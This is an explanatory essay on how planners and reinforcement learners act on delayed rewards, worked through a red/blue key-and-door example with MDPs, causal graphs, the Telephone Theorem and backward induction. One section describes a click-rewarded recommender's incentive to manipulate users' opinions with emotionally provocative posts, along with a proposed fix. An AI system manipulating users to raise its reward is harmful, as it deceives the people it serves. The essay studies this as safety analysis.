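# Acting on distant rewards: how planners and reinforcement learners reach later outcomes, and how to tell that a system is doing so

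## Actions, states and rewards that come later

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a person, animal or machine that chooses actions, often to bring about a later outcome. For example, someone planning a party for next month might call a caterer today. The call puts an entry in the caterer's order book, the entry determines what the kitchen buys three weeks later, and the shopping determines what food is served at the party. If the caterer loses the order book before the shopping is done, the call no longer affects the food. *Optimization at a Distance* (johnswentworth, 2022) uses a party planner to introduce this kind of indirect influence, then applies the idea to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error from numerical rewards. The learner's present action can affect a later reward only through a series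 of changes in the world between now and then.

Reinforcement learning has standard terms for such situations, and most of them are easier to understand with an example small enough to work out by hand.

### A key, three rooms and a door

A door is red or blue with equal chance, and the agent sees which. It takes either a red key or a blue key, then crosses three rooms. In each room it loses the key with probability 0.1, independently of the other rooms, and it cannot go back for a second key. The reward is 1 if the agent reaches the door with the matching key and 0 otherwise. It gets no reward before the door, even for picking the right colour.

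Researchers have long used tasks like this to test whether a learner can connect an early action with a late reward. In *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) used tasks with three phases. The agent first does something that brings no immediate reward, then spends a long time on an unrelated job such as collecting apples, and finally can earn a reward if it acted well in the first phase. *Decision Transformer* (2021) uses a Key-to-Door task on a grid, with a key in the first room, nothing in the second and a door in the third. The agent is rewarded for reaching the door only if it picked up the key. The red-and-blue version has no apples to distract the agent, but it has a wrong key as well as a right one, and a risk of loss that means a good choice can still go unrewarded.

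The key survives one room with probability 0.9, two rooms with probability 0.81, and all three with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, which is the chance of reward if the agent chose the right key. The wrong key never brings a reward, even if it survives all three rooms. An agent that picks at random has the right key half the time, so its chance of reward is 0.5 × 0.729 = 0.3645. An agent that always takes the red key has the same chance, because half of the doors are red.

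| How the agent picks a key | Chance that it takes the right key | Chance of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the door | 1 | 0.729 |
| Picks at random | 0.5 | 0.3645 |
| Always takes red | 0.5 | 0.3645 |
| Always takes the colour the door is not | 0 | 0 |

Luck strongly affects these figures. The random agent collects the reward in more than a third of its attempts, and the agent that never makes a mistake still fails in 27.1% of its own. An observer can therefore learn very little about an agent from a single attempt. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) lists the difficulty of distinguishing a lucky outcome from the result of an informed decision among the main obstacles to learning from delayed feedback.

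### The Markov decision process

The usual formal description of such a task is the Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, divides the world into the agent and its environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each time step t, the environment is in a state Sₜ and the agent chooses an action Aₜ. One step later, the environment is in a new state Sₜ₊₁ and the agent receives a reward Rₜ₊₁, which is a single number. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. For example, if an agent carrying a key moves to the next room and has a 90% chance of arriving with the key still in hand, the transition probability to that state is 0.9.

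A state is "Markov" if it and the current action determine the probabilities of what comes next, so that nothing earlier adds any information. Whether this holds depends more on how the state is defined than on the world. In the key example, the state has to include the agent's position, the colour of the door and the key in the agent's hand, if there is one. Without the key, "third room, red door" doesn't determine the chance of a reward. Once the key is included, knowing how the agent came to choose it adds no information.

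A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent chooses an action from what it has observed. "Take the key that matches the door" is a policy, and so is "take either key with probability 0.5". In many tasks the agent observes only part of the state, so its policy must also use its memory of earlier observations. Here the agent can see the door's colour when it makes its only real choice, so its policy does not need memory.

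One run through the task, from the sight of the door to the reward, is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent receives over an episode, with later rewards discounted if a discount factor is used. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay:

G₀ = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

The key example takes four actions, one to pick a key and three to cross the rooms. Only the last reward, R₄, can be nonzero, so the return is γ³R₄. With the right key, the expected return is 0.729γ³, which is 0.729 without discounting (γ = 1), about 0.707 with γ = 0.99 and about 0.091 with γ = 0.5. With γ = 0, the return is 0 for either key, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to the other. Such an agent, which acts only for the immediate result of its next action, is called myopic.

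For any γ above 0, the right key is still worth more than the wrong one, which is worth nothing. Discounting changes the choice only when an earlier reward is available instead. Suppose a coin worth 0.5 lies beside the keys, and the agent can take it immediately instead of a key. The agent does better to take the right key if γ = 0.99 and the coin if γ = 0.5. The better choice changes at a γ of about 0.88.

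As a rule of thumb for longer tasks, Hung and colleagues say that a reward 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead shrinks to roughly 1/e, or 37%, of its size, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to a time scale of about 100 steps. They also note that designers often discount because leaving out most of the far future makes the learning signal less noisy, so a low γ does not always mean that they place little value on distant rewards.

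The horizon is the number of steps ahead for which outcomes count for the agent, or for which the agent considers them. Outcomes beyond the horizon get no weight, whereas a discount factor gradually reduces the weight of later outcomes. An agent with a horizon of three steps would treat the two keys alike, as the myopic agent does, because the reward comes at the fourth step. The value of a state or action is the expected return from that point onward, and a planner can calculate values by working backwards from the door.

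It matters that the reward comes only at the door. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* warns against rewarding an agent for intermediate achievements. In its chess example, a program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and lose the game. Rewarding the agent in the key example for picking up the matching key would create a different problem. Even a myopic agent would then choose that key, so we could not tell from its choice whether it can act for something three rooms away.

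### Planning and learning

An agent can come to choose the right key through planning or through reinforcement learning. In planning, the agent has a model of the transitions, so it can look up or compute what each action is likely to lead to. A planner that has the loss rate of 0.1 and the rule for the reward can work out 0.729 for one key and 0 for the other before it takes a step. In reinforcement learning, the agent starts without these facts and learns by taking keys, crossing rooms, receiving a reward of 1 or (more often at first) 0, and adjusting its policy. According to *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey of the field, the learning problem simplifies to a planning problem once the environment is known.

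Planning can be hard even when the planner knows how its environment works. Sutton and Barto remark that a person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still fail to solve it. A system can also combine planning with reinforcement learning by using its experience to build a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and then planning with that model.

What the agent needs to observe also depends on what it already knows. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) points out that an agent that knows the transition and reward probabilities can choose optimally by observing only the current state. An agent that does not know them can use its whole history, because past states and rewards are evidence about how the environment works. A learner that failed to open a red door with a blue key last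 week may take the red key today for that reason, but the failure is irrelevant to a planner that already knows the probabilities.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph shows the same process as a diagram of variables, in which an arrow means that one variable directly affects another. In Everitt and colleagues' graph of a Markov decision process, arrows run from each state and action to the next state, and from each state to its reward. An arrow into an action is instead an information link, which shows what the agent can base its choice on.

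For the key example, let D be the colour of the door and A the key that the agent takes. Let K₁, K₂ and K₃ stand for what the agent holds after the first, second and third room (the red key, the blue key or nothing), and let R be the reward at the end. The graph then looks like this:

- an information link from D to A, because the agent sees the door before it chooses;
- a chain A → K₁ → K₂ → K₃ → R, along which the choice of key reaches the reward;
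- an arrow from D to R, because the reward depends on whether the key matches the door.

No arrow runs directly from A to R, or from A to D. Everitt and colleagues give a rule for checking such diagrams. A directed path (a route that follows the arrows) should run from X to Y exactly when an outside change to X could affect Y. For example, swapping the agent's key in the second room can change the reward but not the colour of the door. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies the same idea to an agent's aims. Influencing a variable can be a means to the reward only if the variable is on a directed path from a decision to the reward. Keeping the key until the second room can therefore be a means to the reward. The colour of the door matters just as much to the result, but the agent can't influence it.

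Equations can define an outside change exactly. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) describes how any Markov decision process can be written as deterministic functions with random inputs. In the key example, the random inputs are the colour of the door, a slip in each room with probability 0.1, and any randomness in the policy. These inputs determine everything else. K₁ equals A unless the agent slips in the first room, K₂ equals K₁ unless it slips in the second, and so on up to R, which is 1 if K₃ matches D.

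Galles and Pearl (2013), in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, define an intervention as replacing one equation and leaving the others unchanged. The action do(A = red) replaces the equation that normally determines A with A = red. On the graph, this removes every arrow into A (*Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021), so the agent ends up with the red key whatever colour it saw.

Observing an event can justify inferences that causing it does not. In Galles and Pearl's example, someone who sees that a garden sprinkler is on can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but someone who turns the sprinkler on can't infer either from the fact that it is on.

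The same gap opens in the key example. Suppose an observer keeps a record of an agent that always matches the door. In the episodes in which the agent took the red key, the reward followed with probability 0.729, because this agent takes the red key only when the door is red. Now let the observer force the red key on the agent in every episode. Half of the doors are blue, and the chance of reward falls to

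P(R = 1 | do(A = red)) = 0.5 × 0.729 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3645.

For an agent that picks at random the two figures agree, since its choice never depended on the door in the first place.

An observer can't estimate the second term of that sum, the red key at a blue door, just by watching, because the matching agent never makes that mismatch. More generally, the record of an agent that always chooses well doesn't show what the other choice would have led to. Galles and Pearl's method for calculating effects from observation alone assumes that every combination of values has a positive probability, so it doesn't apply here. The observer must either already know how keys and doors work or intervene to cause a mismatch.

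An agent that picks at random would match the door ten times in a row with probability 1/1024, so after ten matches an observer can largely rule out chance. The observer can also rule out an agent that always takes the red key once a blue door has been matched. But several different systems would still fit a long record of matches. One is a planner that calculates an expected reward of 0.729 for the matching key and 0 for the other each time. Another learned from thousands of rewarded episodes and now runs with a fixed policy. As Everitt and colleagues note, such a system may no longer receive a reward signal but still acts as if it were maximising the reward it had in training. A third could be a simple colour sensor wired to a gripper by an engineer who wanted the colours to match and had never heard of the door's reward. All three take the same keys and succeed in the same 72.9% of episodes,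 so an observer cannot tell from the record alone whether the agent chose the key for the sake of the reward.

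## Drawing the chain from an action to a distant outcome

Before asking whether an agent acts for the sake of a distant outcome, an observer should find out whether the agent's actions can affect that outcome, and by what route. A causal graph can show this even if the observer knows nothing about the agent's internals. The observer draws the chain in four steps: choosing a boundary around the agent, naming a target outside it, listing the layers of variables in between, and checking each layer.

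### Boundary, target and layers

The boundary is the cut in the causal graph that separates the agent from its environment. Arrows going out across it are actions, and arrows coming in are observations. Some models, such as the Markov decision process, have a built-in boundary. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes another, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, in which only actions, observations and rewards cross the boundary. Real systems rarely have such a clear boundary, but a physical or technical barrier is often a good place to start. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who study agency with causal graphs, give a cell wall, skin and the encryption of internal emails as examples. In the example with the keys, the boundary goes around whatever picks the key. The door's colour D comes in as an observation, and the choice A goes out as an action. The keys, the rooms and the door are part of the environment.

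The target is the variable in the environment that the agent is supposed to be steering. The observer has to guess it, and a wrong guess can hide a real influence. For example, the choice of key strongly affects the reward R, but it doesn't change the probability that the agent still has a key when it reaches the door, which is 0.729 for both the red key and the blue key.

An intermediate layer is a set of variables between action and outcome through which all of the action's effect on the outcome passes. Snapshots of the world at successive times are usually the easiest layers to draw. In the key example, a snapshot after each room gives three layers. The main danger is a side route that bypasses the layer. Suppose the caterer from the party example writes each order in a book and also emails it to the butcher. If the caterer loses the book, the meat still arrives, so the book is a layer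 only when combined with the butcher's inbox.

### Checking a layer

A layer L passes the check if an observer who knows its variables would learn nothing more about the target from knowing the action as well:

P(R | L, A) = P(R | L).

The observer can often check this on the graph, without any numbers, by a rule called d-separation. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use it to work out which information can help a decision-maker. The observer traces every path between the action and the target, ignoring which way the arrows point. The known variables block a path if at least one of these conditions holds:

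- the path goes through a known variable W in a chain (X → W → Y) or a fork (X ← W → Y);
- two arrows on the path meet at a variable W (X → W ← Y), and neither W nor anything downstream of W is known.

If the known variables block every path, the layer passes.

One candidate layer is K₂, the key that the agent holds after the second room. K₂ blocks the path A → K₁ → K₂ → K₃ → R, but not the path A ← D → R, which exists because the door's colour affects both the agent's choice and the reward. K₂ alone therefore fails, because although the choice affects the reward only through the key, it also gives information about the door's colour, which this layer leaves out. Adding D blocks the second path, so a layer containing both K₂ and D passes.

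This failure does not show up in the original task, because an agent holding a red key must have taken the red key. It does show up if a slip in the first room swaps the key for one of the other colour instead of losing it, while the other two rooms stay the same. Suppose an agent that always takes the key matching the door leaves the first room with a red key. If it took the red key, the door is red and the chance of reward is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, but if it took the blue key, the door is blue and the chance is 0. An observer who knows only that the agent now has a red key would calculate a chance of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. Once the observer also knows that the door is red, the chance is 0.81 whichever key the agent took at the start.

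Leaving out the door's colour is a problem in the original task too, because the forecast then depends on how the agent chose its key. An agent with a red key after the second room has a 0.9 chance of reward if it always matches the door and a 0.45 chance if it picked at random. With the door's colour in the layer, the forecast for any agent is 0.9 for a match and 0 for a mismatch.

The check can pass the wrong layer when it is run on recorded behaviour instead of a graph. If the agent always picks the key that matches the door's colour, the record contains no mismatches, and any layer that includes the door's colour will pass, even one that leaves out the key. The check therefore needs episodes in which the key is picked at random or the choice is forced.

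### Why the target has to be far away

The four steps give an answer for almost any object, including objects that nobody would call agents. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher who posts as johnswentworth, wrote *Optimization at a Distance* to address three problems with drawing a boundary and treating whatever is inside it as an agent.

One problem is that a rock can pass for an optimiser. Anyone can draw a boundary around a rock, call everything that crosses the boundary an action or an observation, and claim that the rock is optimising for whatever it in fact does. We could say the same of any object, so we learn nothing about rocks or agents from the claim.

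Another problem is the number of interactions between an agent and the world. A human body touches the world over its entire surface, and molecules in a person's hair constantly bump into molecules of air. On a detailed enough graph, each collision is an arrow across the agent's boundary, though few people would count it as an action. The boundary also doesn't seem to be a fixed physical surface. Wentworth says he often identifies with the car when he is driving, and would stop identifying with a limb if he lost it.

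His answer is to look only for agents that optimise things far from themselves, meaning things separated from them by many intermediate layers. The rock's own motions are no distance from the rock, so optimising them doesn't count. A party next month and a reinforcement learner's later reward are both far enough to count. An agent can always translate a distant goal into a score for each of its present actions, as a planner does, but a score for present actions need not correspond to any distant goal.

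Wentworth then argues that only a small summary of what the agent does can travel through many layers. He proposes calling the contents of that summary the agent's actions, and the contents of the summary that comes back its observations. The collisions between hair and air are then mostly excluded, since they affect distant things only through a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. The exact position of the boundary also matters less, because much the same information reaches the next town whether we draw the boundary around the driver or around the driver and the car. Wentworth compares the agent to a phased array, a set of small antennas whose waves add up to one strong wave that can travel a long way.

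A small physical event can still have a large effect at a distance. One commenter on the post gave the example of viruses, and Wentworth agreed that physical size is an imperfect guide to which interactions matter. In the key example, a small detail like the agent's grip belongs in the summary only if a loose grip makes the agent more likely to drop the key.

### The Telephone Theorem

The claim about small summaries rests on Wentworth's Telephone Theorem, named after the whispering game. The theorem applies to a Markov chain M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → …, in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. Here M₀ can be the action, and the later variables can be layers that pass the check.

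*Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's research that supplies formal proofs, states the theorem for variables that are either discrete or absolutely continuous (roughly, variables with a probability density). For any such chain, there are functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, one for each layer, with two properties:

- P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | fₙ(Mₙ)), so the summary fₙ(Mₙ) keeps everything that layer n can reveal about M₀;
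- fₙ(Mₙ) converges in probability to some limiting variable as n grows, so that far along the chain the summary hardly changes from one layer to the next.

The summary can be the set of probabilities of the possible values of M₀ given Mₙ. The proof starts from the fact that information about M₀ can't increase along the chain or fall below zero. It has to level off, so from some point on each layer passes on nearly all the information it received.

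*Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* proves an exact version for a single step, for variables with finitely many values. The step from Mₙ to Mₙ₊₁ loses no information about M₀ exactly when there are two quantities, one calculated from Mₙ and the other from Mₙ₊₁, that are equal with probability 1 and each contain all the information about M₀ in their layer.

For example, suppose an agent in an endless corridor picks a key at random, independently of the door. The summary is the probability that the agent took the red key, given what it now holds. This is 1 if it holds a red key, 0 if it holds a blue key and 0.5 if its hand is empty. The probability that the agent still has its key is 0.729 after three rooms, about 0.35 after ten and about 0.005 after fifty. The summary therefore converges to 0.5, and in the limit it contains no information about which key the agent took.

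Now suppose the agent clips the key to its belt after the third room and can't lose it from then on. The summary stays the same in every later room, and the choice affects a door at any distance with probability 0.729. The theorem covers both corridors, since it implies only that something settles down in the long run, which may be a lasting record of the choice or no record at all.

The theorem is of little use for short chains. It gives neither the number of layers needed for the summary to settle nor an estimate of how much survives before then. With three rooms, the choice is neither safely preserved nor lost, and the figure of 0.729 comes from multiplying the survival rates, not from the theorem. *Natural Abstractions* makes this criticism with the example of a rotating gear, whose speed matters to someone a few feet away but is undetectable from another galaxy because of noise. Most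 summaries that people care about also survive over moderate distances but not very long ones.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the summary is small. Wentworth once described it as basically proven that, in most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits in a summary much smaller than the system. The review agrees that our universe has good small summaries at large distances, but rejects the word "proven" because the theorems don't address the summary's size. In a chain that copied every detail perfectly, every detail would arrive. Wentworth's claim that only a small summary of an action travels far therefore relies partly on how the physical world usually behaves. That assumption seems reasonable for hair and air molecules, but weaker for software, which can store and copy long messages without error.

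The information that arrives may also be impossible to use in practice. The review points out that information theory ignores how much computation it takes to extract information. For example, a one-way permutation scrambles a message so that nobody can feasibly unscramble it, but by the usual measure the scrambled message still contains all the information in the original. An observer could therefore look at a layer of an AI system that contains all the information about the system's choice and see only noise.

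johnswentworth (2023), in *The Lightcone Theorem*, later offered a different result as a possible better foundation for this work, after about a year and a half of relying mainly on the Telephone Theorem. For a chain of a few steps, the practical course is to check the layers and work out how much gets through each one.

### Objections and replies

The comments under Wentworth's post contain most of the serious objections to it. One commenter, Bird Concept, argued that a rock isn't an optimiser because it changes almost nothing around it, whereas a human may leave a messy room cleaner. Wentworth agreed that this is the intuition behind his proposal.

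Bacteria are a harder case because, as another commenter, aysja, pointed out, a bacterium following a chemical gradient seems like an agent even though the chemicals are right beside it. In AXRP's *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an interview, Wentworth describes how *E. coli* tracks the concentration of sugar over time and keeps swimming while it rises. When the concentration falls, the bacterium stops, tumbles in place and sets off in a random direction. It can't change the sugar around it at this instant, but each decision to swim or tumble affects how much sugar it will find later. Wentworth made essentially this point in his reply to aysja, saying that humans and bacteria mostly optimise their own future states, which are far away from their present decisions.

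This reply doesn't rule out the rock, because a rock's future state is also many layers away from its present one. A third commenter, ryan_b, suggested half-seriously that a rock optimises for still being a rock in the future. Wentworth's fuller answer is that distance is only one necessary condition. Another is robustness, which means the optimisation has to keep working when the environment changes. A bacterium moved to another part of the dish will start climbing the gradient there, but a rock cracked in two does nothing to repair itself.

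The same condition matters for aysja's other example, a rock wired to a human who presses buttons according to the rock's internal state. Here the rock does influence distant things, through layers that could all pass the check, yet the human is clearly the optimiser. It seems odd to draw the boundary around the rock, the human alone or the pair. Wentworth replied that his post wasn't meant to settle which boundary is natural. Rewiring the buttons would help to decide. A human who was pressing them for a purpose would probably start to use the rock differently, while the rock would carry on as before. MacDermott and colleagues regard this kind of adaptation as the most important mark of a goal-directed agent. In their example, a man waters his lawn because water makes the grass green, and he probably wouldn't water it if the grass didn't need it.

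An objection by adamShimi applies more directly to AI. He argued that it is easy to tell a rock from a human, and that the difficult cases are agents that pursue a goal badly. Unless we already understand how such a system works inside, its incompetence can make it look as if it isn't an agent. In the key example, an agent might want to match the door but see colours so poorly that it succeeds only 55% of the time. Its chance of reward would be 0.40, against 0.36 for random choice. An observer who counted matches would need about 400 attempts before the gap from 50% was twice the standard error. An agent that wanted to open the door but thought that blue keys open red doors would get no reward, which is worse than chance. Wentworth's post doesn't solve this problem, because a chain from action to target shows that an agent could steer the target, and a clumsy or mistaken agent has the same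 chain as a skilful one.

adamShimi also suspected that the argument assumes the agent already has the right ontology, meaning that it divides the world into the right variables. He suggested that an agent might observe only part of the summary that reaches it. The person drawing the graph faces a similar difficulty. If a log records whether the agent is carrying a key but not the colour of the key, the choice has no visible effect in any room and then suddenly matters at the door. The check can expose this gap, provided the record includes mismatches. Given a red door and a key still in hand, the reward would depend on which key the agent had taken.

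In other cases, two equally correct sets of variables give different pictures. *Natural Abstractions* describes two particles whose positions are always both positive or both negative, so each particle's position carries information about the other's. If we instead describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, that shared information disappears. Physicists use both descriptions, and the theory provides no general way to choose between them.

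Wentworth's picture also leaves out feedback. A commenter called tailcalled pointed out that it has no long paths that run from the agent to the environment, back to the agent and out again, and that handling them is one of the harder parts of the subject. Wentworth accepted this and said the antenna should be a transmitter and a receiver combined. If the agent in the key example could go back for a second key, its later decisions would lie on the path from the first choice to the reward, and each layer would need to include whatever the agent remembers.

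A recommender that optimizes only for the next click can still change what its users believe a year later. Someone judging an AI system has to consider such distant effects even when the system's target is near. Wentworth's reply to a question from Martín Soto overlooks them. Soto asked about an agent that cares only about things close to itself, and Wentworth answered that he probably wouldn't care about such an agent, since it would mostly stay in its own corner of the universe.

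### Which steps an agent has reason to control

After drawing the chain, the observer can ask which of its links an agent has an incentive to influence. Everitt and colleagues define an agent as having an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if its decision could change the expected reward through its effect on X, with its other effects held fixed. Controlling X is then a means of getting the reward.

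The formal definition compares two expectations. Let o be what the agent observes before it decides. Let Xₐ be the value that X would have if the agent took action a, and let R(Xₐ) be the reward if X had that value and the agent's actual decision determined everything else that it affects. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

E[R(Xₐ) | o] ≠ E[R | o].

Suppose the door is red. The optimal agent takes the red key and expects a reward of 0.729. Now let K₂ take the value it would have had if the agent had taken the blue key. The agent then has a blue key or none after the second room, so its expected reward is 0. The two expectations differ, so the agent has an incentive to control K₂. It has no such incentive on D, because it can't change the colour of the door. Every optimal agent also empties the matching key's hook on the key rack, but this is a side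 effect because the reward doesn't depend on the hook.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the reward. When there is such a path, at least one set of numbers and functions that fits the graph produces the incentive, but the actual system may not have it. For instance, the key example would have the same graph if the door opened for any key, because an arrow allows an effect without guaranteeing one. The choice of colour would then make no difference.

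The criterion is most useful where a designer wants to keep an agent from influencing part of the chain. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a system recommends posts to a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect later clicks, so a directed path runs from the decision through the opinions to the reward. The system may therefore gain from changing the opinions, for instance by showing posts that stir up strong emotions if emotional users are easier to predict. The user's original opinions also affect the clicks, but the system can't change them because they precede its decision, so it has no instrumental control incentive on them.

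Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's preferences. The path through the user's changed opinions then no longer leads to the reward, although the recommender still has an incentive to choose posts with many predicted clicks. This works only if the model predicts what the user would click on with their original opinions. If its training data already reflect the effect of earlier posts on those opinions, the problem comes back. To avoid this, they suggest training the model on how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it alone.

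The method has practical limits. It requires a correct causal graph, although designers often know much of it because they built the agent and its objective. It can't show which of two incentives is stronger, and causal graphs don't easily represent relationships that change over time. The method also covers only one decision. For an agent that acts repeatedly, an analyst can fix the policy for its later decisions and study the first one. The key example does this by treating the walk through the rooms as automatic.

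An incentive of this kind is a property of the task and its optimal policies. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes it from intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy. The same graphical criteria apply to both, so the graph can show where an agent might intend to control a variable, but not whether it does. For example, the planner and the colour sensor wired to a gripper have the same graph and the same incentive.

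## Planning: working back from the outcome to the present action

The planner in the key example had only one choice and three rooms, so it could work out each key's value by following it forward to the door. In a task with a choice at every step, there are soon too many possible futures to follow each one, so planners often start from the outcome and work backwards.

### Backward induction and the Bellman equation

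In backward induction, the planner first gives every possible final state a utility, a number for how good that outcome is for the agent. For each state the agent could be in one step earlier, it then calculates the expected utility of each available action and records the highest as the value of that state. It repeats this for each earlier step, using the recorded values in place of the final utilities, until it reaches the present. At each step it needs only the values for the following step, because the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there.

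Suppose the door is red. An agent that has crossed two rooms and still holds the red key has a 0.9 chance of reward, so that state has a value of 0.9. After one room, the agent has a 0.9 chance of reaching that state, which gives a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. When the agent has just taken the red key, the value is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. Holding a blue key or no key has a value of 0 throughout, so the agent should take the red key.

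The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, expresses one step of this calculation:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, r is the reward for the step, and γ is the discount factor. If the task ends at a fixed time, the state s must include the time remaining. The table gives the values in the key example without discounting and with a discount factor of 0.95 per room.

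| Agent's position | Value with γ = 1 | Value with γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Two rooms crossed, matching key in hand | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One room crossed, matching key in hand | 0.81 | 0.770 |
| Matching key just taken | 0.729 | 0.658 |
| About to choose a key | 0.729 | 0.625 |

The top row is the same in both columns because the agent gets the reward on its next step, and the discount applies only to later rewards. By the time the calculation reaches the choice of key, it has applied the discount three times, giving 0.729 × 0.95³, or about 0.625.

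Some tasks have no last step to start from. The lecture notes *Value Iteration and Our First Lower Bound* describe the usual alternative, value iteration, in which the planner starts with any guess at the values and repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to it. If the discount factor γ is below 1, the guesses approach the correct values, and the planner then chooses the action that looks best under the latest guess.

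Working backwards saves a great deal of computation. In *coherence of caches and agents*, Wentworth illustrates this with a game in which a player holds a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it. Each turn offers four options, such as adding 2, and only the final number counts. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, and each further turn would quadruple that number. But a planner that works backwards and stores the value of every number at every turn has only 1,000 entries to fill in, and each is the largest of four entries for the next turn.

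The saving depends on the number of states being manageable. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, note that the work grows only polynomially with the number of states, but that the number of states often grows exponentially with the number of variables describing them. Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality. For instance, a rack of twenty hooks, each with or without a key, has 1,048,576 states.

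### Does distance still make a difference?

Backward induction seems to threaten the idea that there is anything special about optimising a distant outcome. Once the planner has worked back to the present, it has a score for each available action and no longer needs the rest of the calculation. If X is the distant outcome and u is the agent's utility for it, the score is

u′(A) = E[u(X) | do(A)].

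At a red door, u′ is 0.729 for the red key and 0 for the blue one. An agent that liked taking red keys at red doors, and didn't care what happened afterwards, would make the same choice. If every distant goal is equivalent to a goal over present actions, and even a rock can be described as an optimiser of its own actions, then a goal's distance doesn't seem to help us tell whether a system is optimising. Wentworth himself raised this objection when Adam Shimi first suggested to him that optimisation far away might be important.

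Wentworth replies that the equivalence holds in only one direction, because some scores for present actions don't come from any distant goal. His original post did not prove this, but the key example is small enough to check.

Suppose the agent has the right key and can hold it in three ways. A firm grip has a loss rate of 0.05 per room, an ordinary grip 0.1 and a loose grip 0.2, so the chances of reward after three rooms are 0.857, 0.729 and 0.512. If the agent's goal concerns only whether it gets the reward, the score of each grip is

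u′(grip) = u(no reward) + P(reward | do(grip)) × [u(reward) − u(no reward)].

An agent that wants the reward must rank the grips, from best to worst, as firm, ordinary, loose. An agent that wants to avoid it must rank them in the opposite order, and an indifferent agent gives them all the same score. The other four strict rankings, including both that put the ordinary grip first, don't fit any goal about the reward. Similarly, if the agent's two hands hold a key equally well, a preference for the left hand doesn't fit any goal about what happens at the door.

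However, the answer depends on the choice of target. An agent that always takes the red key seems to want the reward at red doors and to avoid it at blue ones, so its choices fit the goal of arriving with a red key but no goal about the reward except indifference. Any fixed rule for choosing a key in the original task fits some goal about the final combination of key and door, because the agent makes only one choice for each door colour and so can never contradict that goal. An observer should therefore name the target before looking at the choices.

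Repeated choices are more informative. Suppose an agent can swap keys freely at a rack in every room and never loses a key, but always keeps the one it has. If it keeps a red key when it could finish with a blue one, red must be at least as good as blue. By the same reasoning, keeping a blue key means blue must be at least as good as red. The two must therefore be equally good, so this policy fits no goal about the final key except indifference.

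*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* generalises this argument to tasks in which actions have deterministic results, the agent sees the whole state, and only the final state has any value. Suppose the same two final states can be reached from two different situations, but the policy heads for one in the first situation and the other in the second. Any utility for which the policy is optimal must then rate those two final states equally. If a chain of such ties connects all the final states, the policy is optimal only for a utility that rates them all the same. Otherwise, the policy is optimal for some utility that rates some final states above others.

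This works only because rewards along the way don't count. If we could choose the reward at every step, we could make any policy optimal by rewarding whatever it does. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the broader point that any history of behaviour fits a utility function that ranks that history above every other. Restricting the goal to distant outcomes makes the claim possible to refute.

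An observer who can read an agent's values as well as watch its choices can use the Bellman equation to check those values without knowing the goal. Wentworth points out that the goal enters only at the last step, and that all earlier values must satisfy the same equation whatever the goal is. Suppose an agent doesn't discount future rewards, and after two rooms it gives the matching key a value of 0.9 and an empty hand a value of 0. The matching key should then have a value of 0.81 after one room. If the agent gives it 0.5 instead, its values don't all come from a goal at the door. They could still come from that goal combined with something nearer, such as a dislike of the second room worth −0.31, and an observer who allows immediate payoffs can explain any set of values this way.

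The theorem has narrow assumptions. Its proof fails if the agent can't see the whole state, because the agent may then act partly to store information for later. The post argues that the assumption of exact optimality matters less, because if a nearly optimal policy makes inconsistent choices, the outcomes in question must still be nearly equal in value. A commenter objected that any system optimises something at a distance if we define the outcome as whatever the system brings about. This objection seems right, and it is the same problem as with the agent that always takes the red key.

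Another commenter on Wentworth's earlier post gave the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants always to act with honour. Bob might fail a test for a purely distant goal even though he makes long-term plans. A system that fails the test therefore doesn't have a purely distant goal, but it may still care about the distant outcome among other things.

### How far ahead the planner looks

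As a rule of thumb, a planner with discount factor γ has an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. This is the sum of the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, so an agent with γ = 0.95 gives the whole future as much weight as 20 undiscounted steps.

A planner's horizon can differ from the one its designer cares about. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish the evaluation horizon, which is part of the task and is used to judge a policy's performance, from the planning horizon, a setting of the algorithm. Designers often shorten the planning horizon to save computation, so a short planning horizon is weak evidence that distant outcomes are irrelevant to the system.

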